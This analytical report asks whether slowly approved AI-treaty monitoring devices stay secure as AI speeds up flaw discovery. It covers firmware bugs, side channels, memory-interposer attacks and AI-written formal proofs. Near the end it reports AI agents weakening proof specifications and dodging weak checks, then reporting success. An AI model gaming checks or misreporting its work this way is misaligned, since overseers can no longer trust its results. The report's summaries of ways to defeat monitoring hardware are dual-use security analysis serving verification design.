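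Some of the published flaws are in the kind of software a monitoring device might contain, including thirteen in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library for small and embedded devices. The most serious of these allowed an attacker to forge the certificates that prove a machine's identity. In a monitoring device, a flaw like that could be worse than a crash, because the monitoring party relies on digital signatures to know that a reading is genuine. These flaws are programming mistakes and don't weaken the underlying mathematics.

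Claude also found a flaw in U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded systems. Anthropic lists the flaw as *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot*. AI's role has changed since 2025, when Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant to look for flaws in U-Boot and two similar programs, GRUB2 and Barebox. The assistant pointed the team towards code that might be faulty, and Microsoft estimated that it saved about a week of work. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's model could find a flaw in EDK II from the code alone and write the fix.

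Models have also become better at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed against widely used browsers and operating systems. One took control of Linux machines remotely, without the user doing anything. Another got past the lock screen of Android phones. The Android attack is the closest of the five to a treaty host's position, because a lock screen is meant to stop someone who is holding the device.

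Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reverse-engineer closed-source software to find ways to attack it, and could turn publicly known flaws that were not yet widely patched into working attacks. The second ability makes a slow rollout of fixes, like the one for EDK II, more dangerous, because attackers can use a released fix to locate the flaw.

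Criminals and spies have access to some of these abilities too. Kuehlmann (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, notes that by June 2026 Google's threat analysts had confirmed the first case of an attacker using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Kuehlmann also reports that Mythos found 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and combinations of firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. Mythos solved 73% of a set of expert-level security tasks on which every earlier language model had scored zero.

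### How soon attacks follow disclosure

According to VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its confirmed exploitation fell from 1.6 years in 2020 to 21 days in 2025.

The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The measure leaves out flaws that nobody ever exploits. If the years refer to when a flaw was disclosed, it also misses late attacks on recent flaws. A flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 cannot be in the figures yet, while one disclosed in 2020 and first used in 2023 already is. VulnCheck sells early warning, so it has an interest in showing that attacks come quickly. The 2025 figures are also too early to show the effect of the models that found the EDK II flaw.

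That flaw had gone about 40 days without a known attack when ThreatRoundup checked. Attackers may have found it inconvenient to use, or may have used it without anyone noticing. Companies watch firmware much less closely than operating systems, so an attack could go unseen for longer.

### What AI misses, and what people found without it

Counts like Anthropic's don't measure how many flaws the models missed. In a podcast from Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, the hosts discuss Bad Epoll, a serious Linux kernel flaw that Mythos missed. They still thought AI had been useful. A model's notes on its reasoning may alert a human researcher to suspicious behaviour, and once somebody understands a flaw, AI can speed up building a demonstration attack. A miss also matters less to an attacker, who needs only one usable flaw, than to a reviewer trying to find them all.

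People were finding plenty of firmware flaws before AI could help, for example in baseboard management controllers, the small separate computers that let administrators control a server even when its main system is off. These controllers resemble monitoring devices in some ways, since they are always on, have their own firmware and get little attention. The conference slides *DEFCON34 LightsOut* list six pieces of published research on such controllers and related tools from 2019 alone.

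In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. In another episode, Eclypsium's hosts said that most of the weaknesses they discuss are of familiar kinds, but that attackers' incentives and tools have changed. AI therefore accounts for part of the rise in firmware discoveries, but firmware was already in poor condition.

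### Side channels

Side-channel attacks require measurements. In power analysis, for example, the attacker records how much power a chip draws while it uses a secret key. The attacker then guesses a small part of the key, predicts how the power draw should vary if the guess is right, and compares the prediction with the recordings. The correct guess should fit best, and the attacker repeats the process for each part to recover the whole key.

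The number of recordings depends on how strongly the power draw is related to the secret. Mangard, Oswald and Popp give a rule of thumb in their textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* (2007):

number of recordings ≈ 28 ÷ ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the measured power and the power predicted from the correct guess. With a correlation of 0.1, the attacker needs about 2,800 recordings. If the designer adds enough noise to lower the correlation to 0.01, the attacker needs about 280,000. AI cannot make the chip run faster while the attacker collects these recordings, but it may extract more information from each one.

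Machine learning has been speeding up the discovery of side-channel flaws for some years. For *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023), Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on recordings of chips' power use. Specialists normally clean up such recordings and adjust their methods for each new chip, but the Google system needed neither step. It broke four protected implementations of a digital-signature scheme and also worked on a protected version of AES, a standard cipher, with results comparable to those of the best existing attacks. The researchers wanted chip designers to use it to test their own defences with less work, but it could save attackers the same work.

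A more recent example, *Whisper Leak* (2025) by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, uses network traffic from encrypted conversations with AI chatbots. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. The researchers trained classifiers to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, and tested them on 28 language models. They estimated how the classifiers would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many of the models, every conversation the classifier flagged was on the topic, and it caught between 5% and 20% of the conversations on that topic.

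The network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues retimes traffic to stop the host from sending hidden messages. Whisper Leak is a reason to also check that the tap does not reveal the size and timing of packets to the monitoring party.

In both studies, people chose what to measure and built the experiment, and machine learning analysed the results. Neither study shows a language model finding a new side channel by itself, as Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw. Poschmann argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that language models have less to offer here, because they are good at connecting distant parts of a large body of code, while the code of a cryptographic chip is fairly small and mathematically well defined. The hard part is getting a faint signal out of careful measurements, and specialists already use advanced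 statistics for that. Poschmann expects AI to speed up some of the work, such as running experiments and interpreting data, but expects the gain to be "more incremental than transformational".

The argument is convincing for an ordinary attacker, who may have trouble obtaining the device, but less so for a state with a spare copy, a laboratory and years to work on it. That state can collect as many recordings as it likes, so its main constraint may be a shortage of specialists, and Google's system reduced the need for their expertise.

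### Physical attacks

Recent physical attacks on secure hardware have been alarming for reasons that have little to do with AI. Several broke trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Confidential computing depends on these environments. A processor with one can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and running the approved software. An on-chip monitor for an AI treaty would probably rely on something similar.

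In 2025, three research projects attacked the connection between the processor and its memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and can observe or alter what passes through. De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built the one described in *Battering RAM* (2025) for about $50. It acts like plain wiring while the computer checks its memory at start-up. Later it redirects memory addresses, which gives the attacker access to protected data. This is much like the hidden switch that Kouzes and Fuller warned about.

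Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech, Christina Garman of Purdue University and their colleagues built the other two. *WireTap* (2025) worked on servers with an older type of memory, and *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the approach to DDR5, the current type. Both exploited the processors' predictable memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could make an unprotected machine appear to be a protected one. *TEE.fail* also used this to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips.

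*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, reports the first successful Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics chip. In a Rowhammer attack, which doesn't require opening the machine, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for about a decade. The team produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, and a single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80% to below 1%. The team saw no flips on the two other Nvidia chips it tested. Error-correcting memory blocks the attack but reduces speed somewhat.

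| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Interposer costing about $50 | Physical access to the memory |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software |
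| GPUHammer | Nvidia A6000 | None | Permission to run programs on the same chip |

None of these teams credited AI with finding or carrying out its attack. In *GPUHammer*, AI models were the targets. The work required hardware engineers with detailed knowledge of how memory behaves, but very little money. Intel and AMD do not intend their products to resist interposers.

Old physical attacks can also come back into use. Eclypsium's podcast describes a new lightweight tool for the "cold boot" attack, which researchers introduced in 2008. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after they lose power, so someone who restarts a machine quickly enough can copy those contents, including any encryption keys.

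AI's absence does not show that monitoring devices are safe from physical attack. A host that can afford to build a data centre can afford a $1,000 interposer. Enclosures and seals have to protect the devices from these attacks.

### Whether hardware will follow software

Specialists disagree about how much of this will change. Kuehlmann thinks the recent results in software are a reason to ask whether chips are next and what might be done about it. Poschmann thinks hardware, and side channels in particular, will continue to require specialist skill.

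Kuehlmann and Poschmann both have a commercial interest in the answer. Kuehlmann runs the security business of Arteris, which sells technology to chip designers, and those designers have more reason to buy security products if they expect AI to find flaws in their chips. Poschmann is a vice president of PQShield, which sells cryptographic hardware and software and benefits if customers believe that security takes expert knowledge that AI cannot replace. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but evidence from people without a commercial stake would be better.

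Some of the disagreement disappears when different kinds of hardware flaws are considered separately. Engineers design modern chips by writing code that describes the circuits. A model that can find a mistake in EDK II may well be able to find one in a circuit description, so AI could speed up the discovery of chip design flaws much as it has for software flaws. An attacker would need the design files, but under a treaty both sides might have them, because inspectors would need to check the design against the agreed requirements.

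Cankaya describes sabotage during manufacturing in which someone alters only the impurities in the silicon. This change does not appear in the design files, so a model could not detect it without measurements of the finished chip, however good it became at reading code. Most power and radio leaks also require measurements to detect, because they depend on how a particular chip and circuit board behave when they are running.

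AI could plausibly still speed up laboratory work by writing the software that controls the instruments, suggesting what to measure next, or helping an engineer lay out an interposer. The published attacks from 2025 give no sign of these uses. Stronger evidence of a speed-up would be a case in which people without specialist training used AI to go from an unfamiliar device to a working side-channel or physical attack.

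How much AI speeds up the search for flaws in the network tap depends partly on whether its designers build the traffic-cleaning logic into an FPGA, which they have yet to decide. Cankaya expects a treaty to require this. It would remove a lot of ordinary software, but the engineers would still describe the circuits in code, which both reviewers and a would-be attacker could give to an AI model on the day they received it.

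## Whether a long approval cycle makes a device insecure

The case against slowly approved devices rests on five premises:

1. The design stays the same for years.
2. It contains flaws that nobody has found yet.
3. The adversary can study a copy in secret.
4. AI raises the rate at which people find flaws.
5. The adversary can use a flaw without anyone noticing.

If all five hold, the adversary will probably defeat the device before it leaves service. In 2017, before AI could find flaws by itself, Haddal and colleagues came close to this conclusion when they warned about slow approval. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argue that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a known flaw, or on keeping its details secret to stay safe. They also expect AI to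 help defenders, but call their predictions speculation.

### A design that stays the same

RAND, a US research institute, found that, on average, mobile phones receive minor updates every 20 days and industrial control systems every 178 days. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives suppliers 120 days to fix a reported flaw, and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A jointly approved device would be hard to update this quickly, because both parties would have to review each change.

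Two mathematical models show why repair matters so much. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI makes attackers four times faster. If it makes defenders four times faster too, the typical number of open flaws does not change. If only the attackers speed up, the number rises sharply. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a condition for an attacker to stop searching altogether:

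defender's discovery rate × defender's repair rate > threshold

AI raises the threshold by making it easier for the attacker to search for flaws. If nobody can repair a device in service, its repair rate is zero, and the defender cannot meet the condition no matter how many flaws it finds.

One advantage of a fixed design is that nobody adds new flaws to it. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for packages used with Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript programs. In 2026, almost half of the advisories concerned a type of flaw that the package's developers had fixed there before. Up to 2024, that share never rose above 10% in any year. AI-assisted searches for flaws may explain much of the rise, but AI-assisted programming may also be adding flaws. A treaty device would avoid that second problem after approval.

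### Undiscovered flaws

The number of flaws in a device depends heavily on how much code it contains. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) counted the security flaws reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and found an average of 6.6 per million lines of code.

Recent counts can be far higher. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, has about 185,000 lines of code. Its lead developer writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) that the project had confirmed 81 security flaws so far that year. That is about 440 per million lines, more than 60 times the OpenBSD figure. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Ozment and Schechter grouped related flaws together and many of the curl flaws are very minor. A count of known flaws also depends on how hard people have looked.

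An adversary needs a flaw it can use, and usable flaws are rarer than flaws in general. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the curl project had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 and was about to publish a third. Good design can also mean that one flaw is not enough. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI models found many flaws in the browser but failed to get around some of its layered defences.

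Almost any device with software will therefore contain flaws, but a small device with several layers of protection might contain none that an adversary can use.

### Secret study and undetected use

Designers plan for an adversary with a nation's resources and probably a spare copy of the device, so it is hard to dispute that the adversary could work in secret. Cankaya accepts that a host could test attacks on a replica and use only the reliable ones. This rehearsal lowers the risk of a clumsy attempt, but the host would still need a flaw that open testing had missed, and there may not be one. The attack would also have to get through every layer of defence each time.

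How much AI helps the attacker is more disputed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) disputes that making flaws cheaper to find makes attackers proportionally more capable. It cites a Verizon report in which attackers exploited software flaws in 20% of breaches and abused stolen credentials in 22%. It adds that the exploited flaws are often already public, on systems whose owners have not installed the fix. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* says that governments' experienced cyber units also still rely mainly on known exploits.

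This is good news for a company that installs updates promptly, but not for a treaty device that nobody can patch. Each time someone publishes a flaw in one of the device's commercial components, the host gets a possible way in without having to find the flaw itself. The host also has fewer alternatives than a criminal attacking a company, since a sealed monitor has no employees to trick into giving up a password.

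Whether the host could exploit a flaw unnoticed depends on the rest of the monitoring system. A false reading from a device that works alone might never be detected, but if other devices or later checks would contradict it, the host would have to defeat those too.

### If the supply of flaws never runs out

A simple model can show how the length of exposure affects risk. It assumes that the adversary finds usable flaws at a constant average rate, regardless of how many it has already found. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured this rate for a treaty device.

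chance of finding at least one usable flaw = 1 − exp(−rT)

Here r is the average number of usable flaws the adversary finds per year, and T is the exposure period in years. Suppose approval takes four years and the device stays in service for ten, so T is 14. If the adversary finds an average of one usable flaw every 20 years (r = 0.05), it has about a 50% chance of finding at least one during those 14 years. If AI makes the search ten times faster (r = 0.5), the chance rises to about 99.9%. Keeping the chance below 5% would require a rate lower than one usable flaw every 270 years.

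curl's record gives a rough idea of which rates are realistic. Three high-severity flaws in a little under six years is about 0.5 a year. If the rate is proportional to the amount of code, a program a tenth of curl's size would have a rate of about 0.05. This comparison is loose, since people all over the world examine curl and its developers keep adding code. A flaw that is serious for curl's users also might not let a host falsify a treaty record.

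The rate would probably rise during the exposure period as AI tools improved. If it started at 0.05 and doubled every four years, the chance of at least one usable flaw in 14 years would be about 95%.

### Why exposure starts before installation

The exposure period starts when the adversary first sees the design, not at installation, because the adversary can save any flaws it finds and exploit them once the device is in use. Under Brotz's scheme, both parties see the design as the work proceeds, and a host that builds the device knows the design from the start.

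In the constant-rate model, an adversary that finds 0.5 usable flaws a year has an 86% chance of finding at least one before a device with a four-year approval cycle is installed. At 0.05 a year, the chance is 18%.

The adversary may have had much longer than the approval period to study commercial components. The EDK II flaw was 18 years old when AI found it, so a new device built on that firmware would have contained a flaw older than the device's design. But designers change the device during approval, and some of those changes will remove flaws that the adversary has already found. The adversary therefore has the whole approval period to study a part of the design only if the parties settled that part early.

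In this example, the long service life contributes more to the risk than the long approval cycle, so faster approval alone would do little to solve the problem. Cutting approval from four years to one while keeping the ten-year service life would lower the adversary's chance from 50% to 42% at the slower rate and from 99.9% to 99.6% at the faster one.

### If reviewers can find the flaws first

In a rival model, a design contains a limited number of usable flaws, and reviewers with AI can search for them before the device enters service. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released fixes for the flaws that Mythos had found, its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could soon find them all.

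Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because some flaws took too much work to find. Months of expert work on a single flaw could be worth it for an attacker, but defenders could not do that for every flaw. If AI makes all of them easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla says it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, and that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it has seen from Mythos. It warns that this depends on keeping software simple enough for people to understand, which may become harder as AI writes more of it.

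*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models flaws as a pool that new code adds to and discovery removes from. A fixed design fits this model better than Firefox does. It gets no new code, so discovery eventually empties the pool. During approval, the pool shrinks because the designers can fix whatever the reviewers find. After approval, a flaw that is found but not repaired stays in the device, and the only change is that someone now knows about it.

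Suppose a design starts with N usable flaws, and reviewers have a probability d of finding and removing each one before the device enters service. If the outcomes are independent, then:

chance that no usable flaw survives = d^N

| Share of flaws that reviewers find (d) | Chance that none survives, N = 5 | Chance that none survives, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | About 14% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
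| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

If a device has five flaws and reviewers have a 99% chance of finding each one, they will probably find them all. If it has fifty, they will miss at least one about 39% of the time. The adversary will succeed less often than that, because it still has to find a flaw the reviewers missed. If it had a 50% chance of finding each missed flaw, it would end up with a usable one in about 22% of cases.

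Reviewers may struggle to find 99% of flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three publicly available models could find six known flaws, giving each model three attempts per flaw. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts but never found three of the flaws. This suggests that some flaws are much harder to find than others and that repeated attempts may not be enough. If every attempt at every flaw had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts per flaw would be enough to find 99% of them, which would be affordable at about $3.40 per attempt.

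Reviewers should find more flaws if they use different models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI tools could find flaws that another AI system had already discovered in real software. The tools found most of the flaws across all runs, but no single run found most of them. Repeating runs found more flaws, and dividing the same number of runs among different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. The test was easier than a real review because the tools received the files that contained the flaws.

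Reviewers search first, but the adversary can keep searching until the last device leaves service. By then, its tools may be ten years newer than those the reviewers used. A review that finds 99% of the flaws today's tools can detect may find a much smaller share of those that future tools will detect, and d depends on the second share.

### The older dispute over whether flaws run out

Researchers were arguing about this long before AI could search for flaws. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the work of finding and fixing flaws was making software measurably safer. If it was, people should find fewer new flaws in a given release as it gets older. The Goel–Okumoto model, a standard tool in software reliability, expresses this as:

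discovery rate = N × b × exp(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at the start, b is the rate at which people find any particular flaw, and t is the time since release. The overall rate of discovery falls because fewer flaws remain.

Rescorla examined releases of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. Even under assumptions chosen to favour depletion, half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no depletion.

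Rescorla's database did not reliably show when each flaw had first entered the software. Ozment and Schechter tried to correct this by tracing each OpenBSD flaw through the project's records of code changes. People reported 58 of the flaws already present in the first version they studied during the first half of the 7.5-year study, and 28 during the second. They estimated that about 68% of these original flaws had been found by the end.

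*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily safer.

The evidence for depletion is therefore fairly good, at least for software whose developers work hard on security, but depletion was slow when people did most of the searching. If reviewers found only 68% of the flaws in a treaty device, a design that started with five would have about a one-in-seven chance of entering service with none. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how much effort people put into searching, so they could not tell a shortage of flaws from a loss of interest in finding them.

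AI should speed up the depletion of flaws, and Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed a test for this. If tools can find almost every flaw, the average age of newly reported flaws should fall towards zero as the old ones run out. In April 2026, curl's figures showed no sign of this, and the number of bug fixes was not falling either. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to running out of flaws, but cautioned that one project is weak evidence.

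Later results from curl are mixed on whether repeated AI scanning leaves few flaws to find. According to daily.dev, Mythos confirmed only one flaw in curl in May, a minor one, after three other AI tools had led to 200–300 bug fixes. That suggested few flaws were left. But by the autumn, the maintainers were preparing to fix 22 more flaws in one release, including the high-severity one. Unless that flaw was in recently added code, all of those tools had missed it. In November, a new Anthropic scanning service reported 45 flaws, of which Stenberg and the other maintainers accepted five, all of low severity.

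Serious flaws may be getting scarcer in curl, even though minor ones aren't. But curl is a poor test of what would happen to a fixed design, because its developers merged over 300 changes in little more than three weeks that autumn. A better test would be to freeze one version, run each new generation of AI tools on it, and see whether they eventually stop finding new exploitable flaws.

### Whether two searches find the same flaws

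A review also protects a device better if reviewers tend to find the same flaws as the adversary. Reviewers might remove a hundred flaws and barely reduce the adversary's chances if the adversary would have found different ones. Security researchers call two people independently finding the same flaw a rediscovery, or collision.

For many years, the evidence suggested that collisions were rare. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of exploits for flaws that were unknown to the public. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders discovered almost 6% of the flaws in a given year. If that rate stayed constant, they would discover about 58% of the flaws over a 14-year exposure period.

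Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection Ablon and Bogart studied was small and perhaps unusual. It also notes that they measured how often flaws became public, while the greater worry is how often a rival government finds flaws and keeps them secret.

Different people now seem to find the same flaw much more often, at least in popular open-source software. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, as saying that reports to the kernel's security mailing list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to spring 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the list was receiving duplicates from different people every day, which had never happened before. The kernel's documentation now warns that flaws found with AI often reach several researchers on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*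 (2026). Torvalds, who created Linux, considers such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reports.

This gives reviewers a better chance of removing the flaws that an adversary with similar tools would find. But the duplicates come from many people running the same few tools on the same public code, and they are probably the easier flaws to find. A state might have a model that nobody outside its government can use, and reviewers might miss the most useful flaws it finds.

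### Why the size of the device matters

The amount of code in a device largely determines which of the two models describes it better. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the discovery rate is proportional to the number of flaws that remain. If a program has thousands of usable flaws, removing fifty barely changes the rate, so the supply is effectively unlimited. Removing four flaws from a program that has only five cuts the rate by 80%, and removing the fifth reduces it to zero.

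If a program had as many flaws per line as people confirmed in curl in 2026, it would have five flaws in about 11,000 lines of code and fifty in about 114,000. A device could probably run more code than this and still have as few usable flaws, since most of the flaws in curl are minor. It would need to run less code if future tools find many flaws that current tools miss.

The network taps in Cankaya's proposed system would contain no ordinary software, and each would do a narrow job. Reviewers could plausibly find every usable flaw in a tap's logic before approval. A long service life would then add little risk from such flaws. But a new physical attack, such as a way to open the enclosure without leaving a trace, could still defeat every copy of the tap.

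The computers that re-run a host's declared AI work are harder to secure. They have to be programmable and fast enough to run large models, and Cankaya accepts that they will need a larger trusted computing base, which gives an adversary more to attack. Reviewers are unlikely to find every flaw in such a system, so it is safer to use the constant-rate model. Cankaya would keep these computers off outside networks, have different machines repeat the same work, and limit what they can disclose, so that an adversary would need more than one flaw to cheat.

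## Whether AI can speed approval as much as it speeds attack

Reviewers can use the same kinds of AI as attackers to find flaws, and they can fix those flaws until the design is final. But approval also involves negotiating, manufacturing and testing real equipment, which AI speeds up much less. If AI shortened those steps as much as it shortens the search for flaws, slow approval would stop being a special weakness.

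### Comparing a device with its requirements

Seven of the eight functional comparisons on Brotz's list are between files or drawings. The eighth checks a finished circuit board against its layout, which involves measuring the board. AI could help with the other seven by making the comparisons or by building the missing tools for them.

A language model could compare source code with requirements and list every function that no requirement mentions. Inspectors would then quickly know what to question. An empty list would be weaker evidence, since the model might have missed a well-disguised switch.

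Comparing a compiled program with its source code is harder, but reviewers can avoid this step by proving that the compiled program itself meets the requirements. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a program on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. This approach doesn't require reviewers to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. It would also shorten Brotz's chain of checks, leaving an adversary fewer weak points to target.

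Engineers already use software to check that a chip's layout matches its circuit description, and Brotz suggested borrowing tools from chip manufacturers. Under a treaty, each side would also have to trust the software. AI could make it easier for each side to write its own version and compare the results. Checking an FPGA may also require reviewers to work out the format of the file that configures it, because most manufacturers do not publish that format.

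There is less evidence of AI reviewing hardware than software, but Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the company Harmonic is verifying hardware designs as well as C programs.

Reviewers would also use AI to search the design for flaws, and people would have to check what it found. Anthropic and six security firms assessed 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. In a treaty review, even a false alarm could take time, because both parties would have to agree that it was false.

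### Proofs written by AI

Searching a program for flaws can reveal some but can't show that none remain. A proof can rule out some kinds of flaw. Reviewers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program always does it. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, a small program called a proof checker verifies that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

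Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. In 2026, several teams had AI write them for real programs.

| Software | What the proofs establish | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|
| xv6, a small operating system, with seven of its programs | The system shows only permitted output and its core stays intact | 1.6 million lines of proof, in 102 days |
| Test program built from Signal's messaging code | Secrecy and authentication of messages | 6.5 million lines |
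| 123 open-source libraries | No crash on any input of up to 64 MB | About 180 million lines |
| Cryptographic and network software in the SPARK language | No run-time errors, plus correct results for selected functions | Supervision cost 20–40 times less than for comparable proofs by hand |

The xv6 project is the most useful guide for a monitoring device, because it covers everything from the first instruction after power-on. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved theorems about xv6's kernel, the core that controls the machine. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the project needed about 240 lines of proof for each. One theorem states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. This holds even if the power fails or several processors interfere with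 one another's timing.

AI agents wrote the proofs, but the two researchers designed the method and decided what to prove. The researchers typed 6,058 instructions, half of them 13 words or shorter, and the agents ran for 2,153 hours in total. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, an operating system that MIT has long used for teaching, and one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor that xv6 runs on. The bug in the processor model is modest evidence that the same methods can find mistakes in hardware descriptions.

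In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of compiled code from the Signal messaging app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. This is less of a drawback for a treaty, because a monitoring device might also need only a small part of a library.

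Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest effort, on the 123 libraries. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a failure. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

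A proof of this kind would probably have exposed the memory error in EDK II, but it would not expose a hidden switch, because a radiation monitor that reports a false pass without crashing would still satisfy the proof.

In the finite-flaw model, a proof raises the share of flaws found to 100% for the kinds of flaw that the theorem rules out and leaves it unchanged for other kinds. Unlike the results of any other kind of review, a valid proof stays true however good attack tools become, so an attacker would have to look for something the proof left out.

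### What a proof leaves out

The specification may be wrong. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their theorem about recovering files after a crash established nothing about recovery, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Earlier, agents had changed specifications to make proofs easier.

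Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove if that gets the proof accepted, and recommends that human experts control the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that an agent in the SPARK project tried to get around weak checks and then reported success. These agents were not working for a rival state, but a host's agent would be, and it might weaken a specification on purpose.

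Somebody therefore has to read the specification closely, and it can be long. The xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions and 21,000 lines that describe the processor, which together are nearly four times as long as the kernel. However, the processor description is public and reusable, so treaty partners could approve it once and use it for many devices.

The theorem may also protect only one party. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program on the machine cannot leak data to another. This might be acceptable to a monitoring party that wants correct readings, but a host worried about its secrets would also need a theorem about leaks.

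Even with the right specification, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the chip, and the real chip may behave differently. In one harmless example, developers had tested the xv6 kernel only on QEMU, a program that imitates a processor. QEMU starts with a memory feature switched on that the RISC-V standard leaves off. The proof exposed the mismatch because the model followed the standard. If the model had copied QEMU's mistake, the proof could have succeeded and the kernel could still have failed on a real chip.

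The model also omits power use and radio emissions, so the proof does not cover those side channels. The proof would remain valid even if a factory altered the impurities in the silicon or someone replaced the chip after delivery. Inspectors would still need to check that the program on the device exactly matches the one in the proof, and they would need seals to show that nobody has opened the device since.

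### The steps that AI does not shorten

Negotiators still have to agree on what the device may do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. This could lengthen negotiations between rivals, because a formal specification has to settle awkward details that treaty language can leave vague. AI can draft the options and point out contradictions, but it can't decide how much a government is willing to reveal.

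Building the equipment also takes time. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a programme to develop a secure processor and a protective enclosure for AI chips. They think three years and about $30 million could produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. AI might shorten the design work, but a factory still has to make each new version of a chip.

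Inspectors then have to take some of the finished chips apart. AI could compare images of a chip with its layout much faster than people can, but a laboratory still has to remove the chip's layers and photograph them. If the inspectors find a defect, the factory may have to start again.

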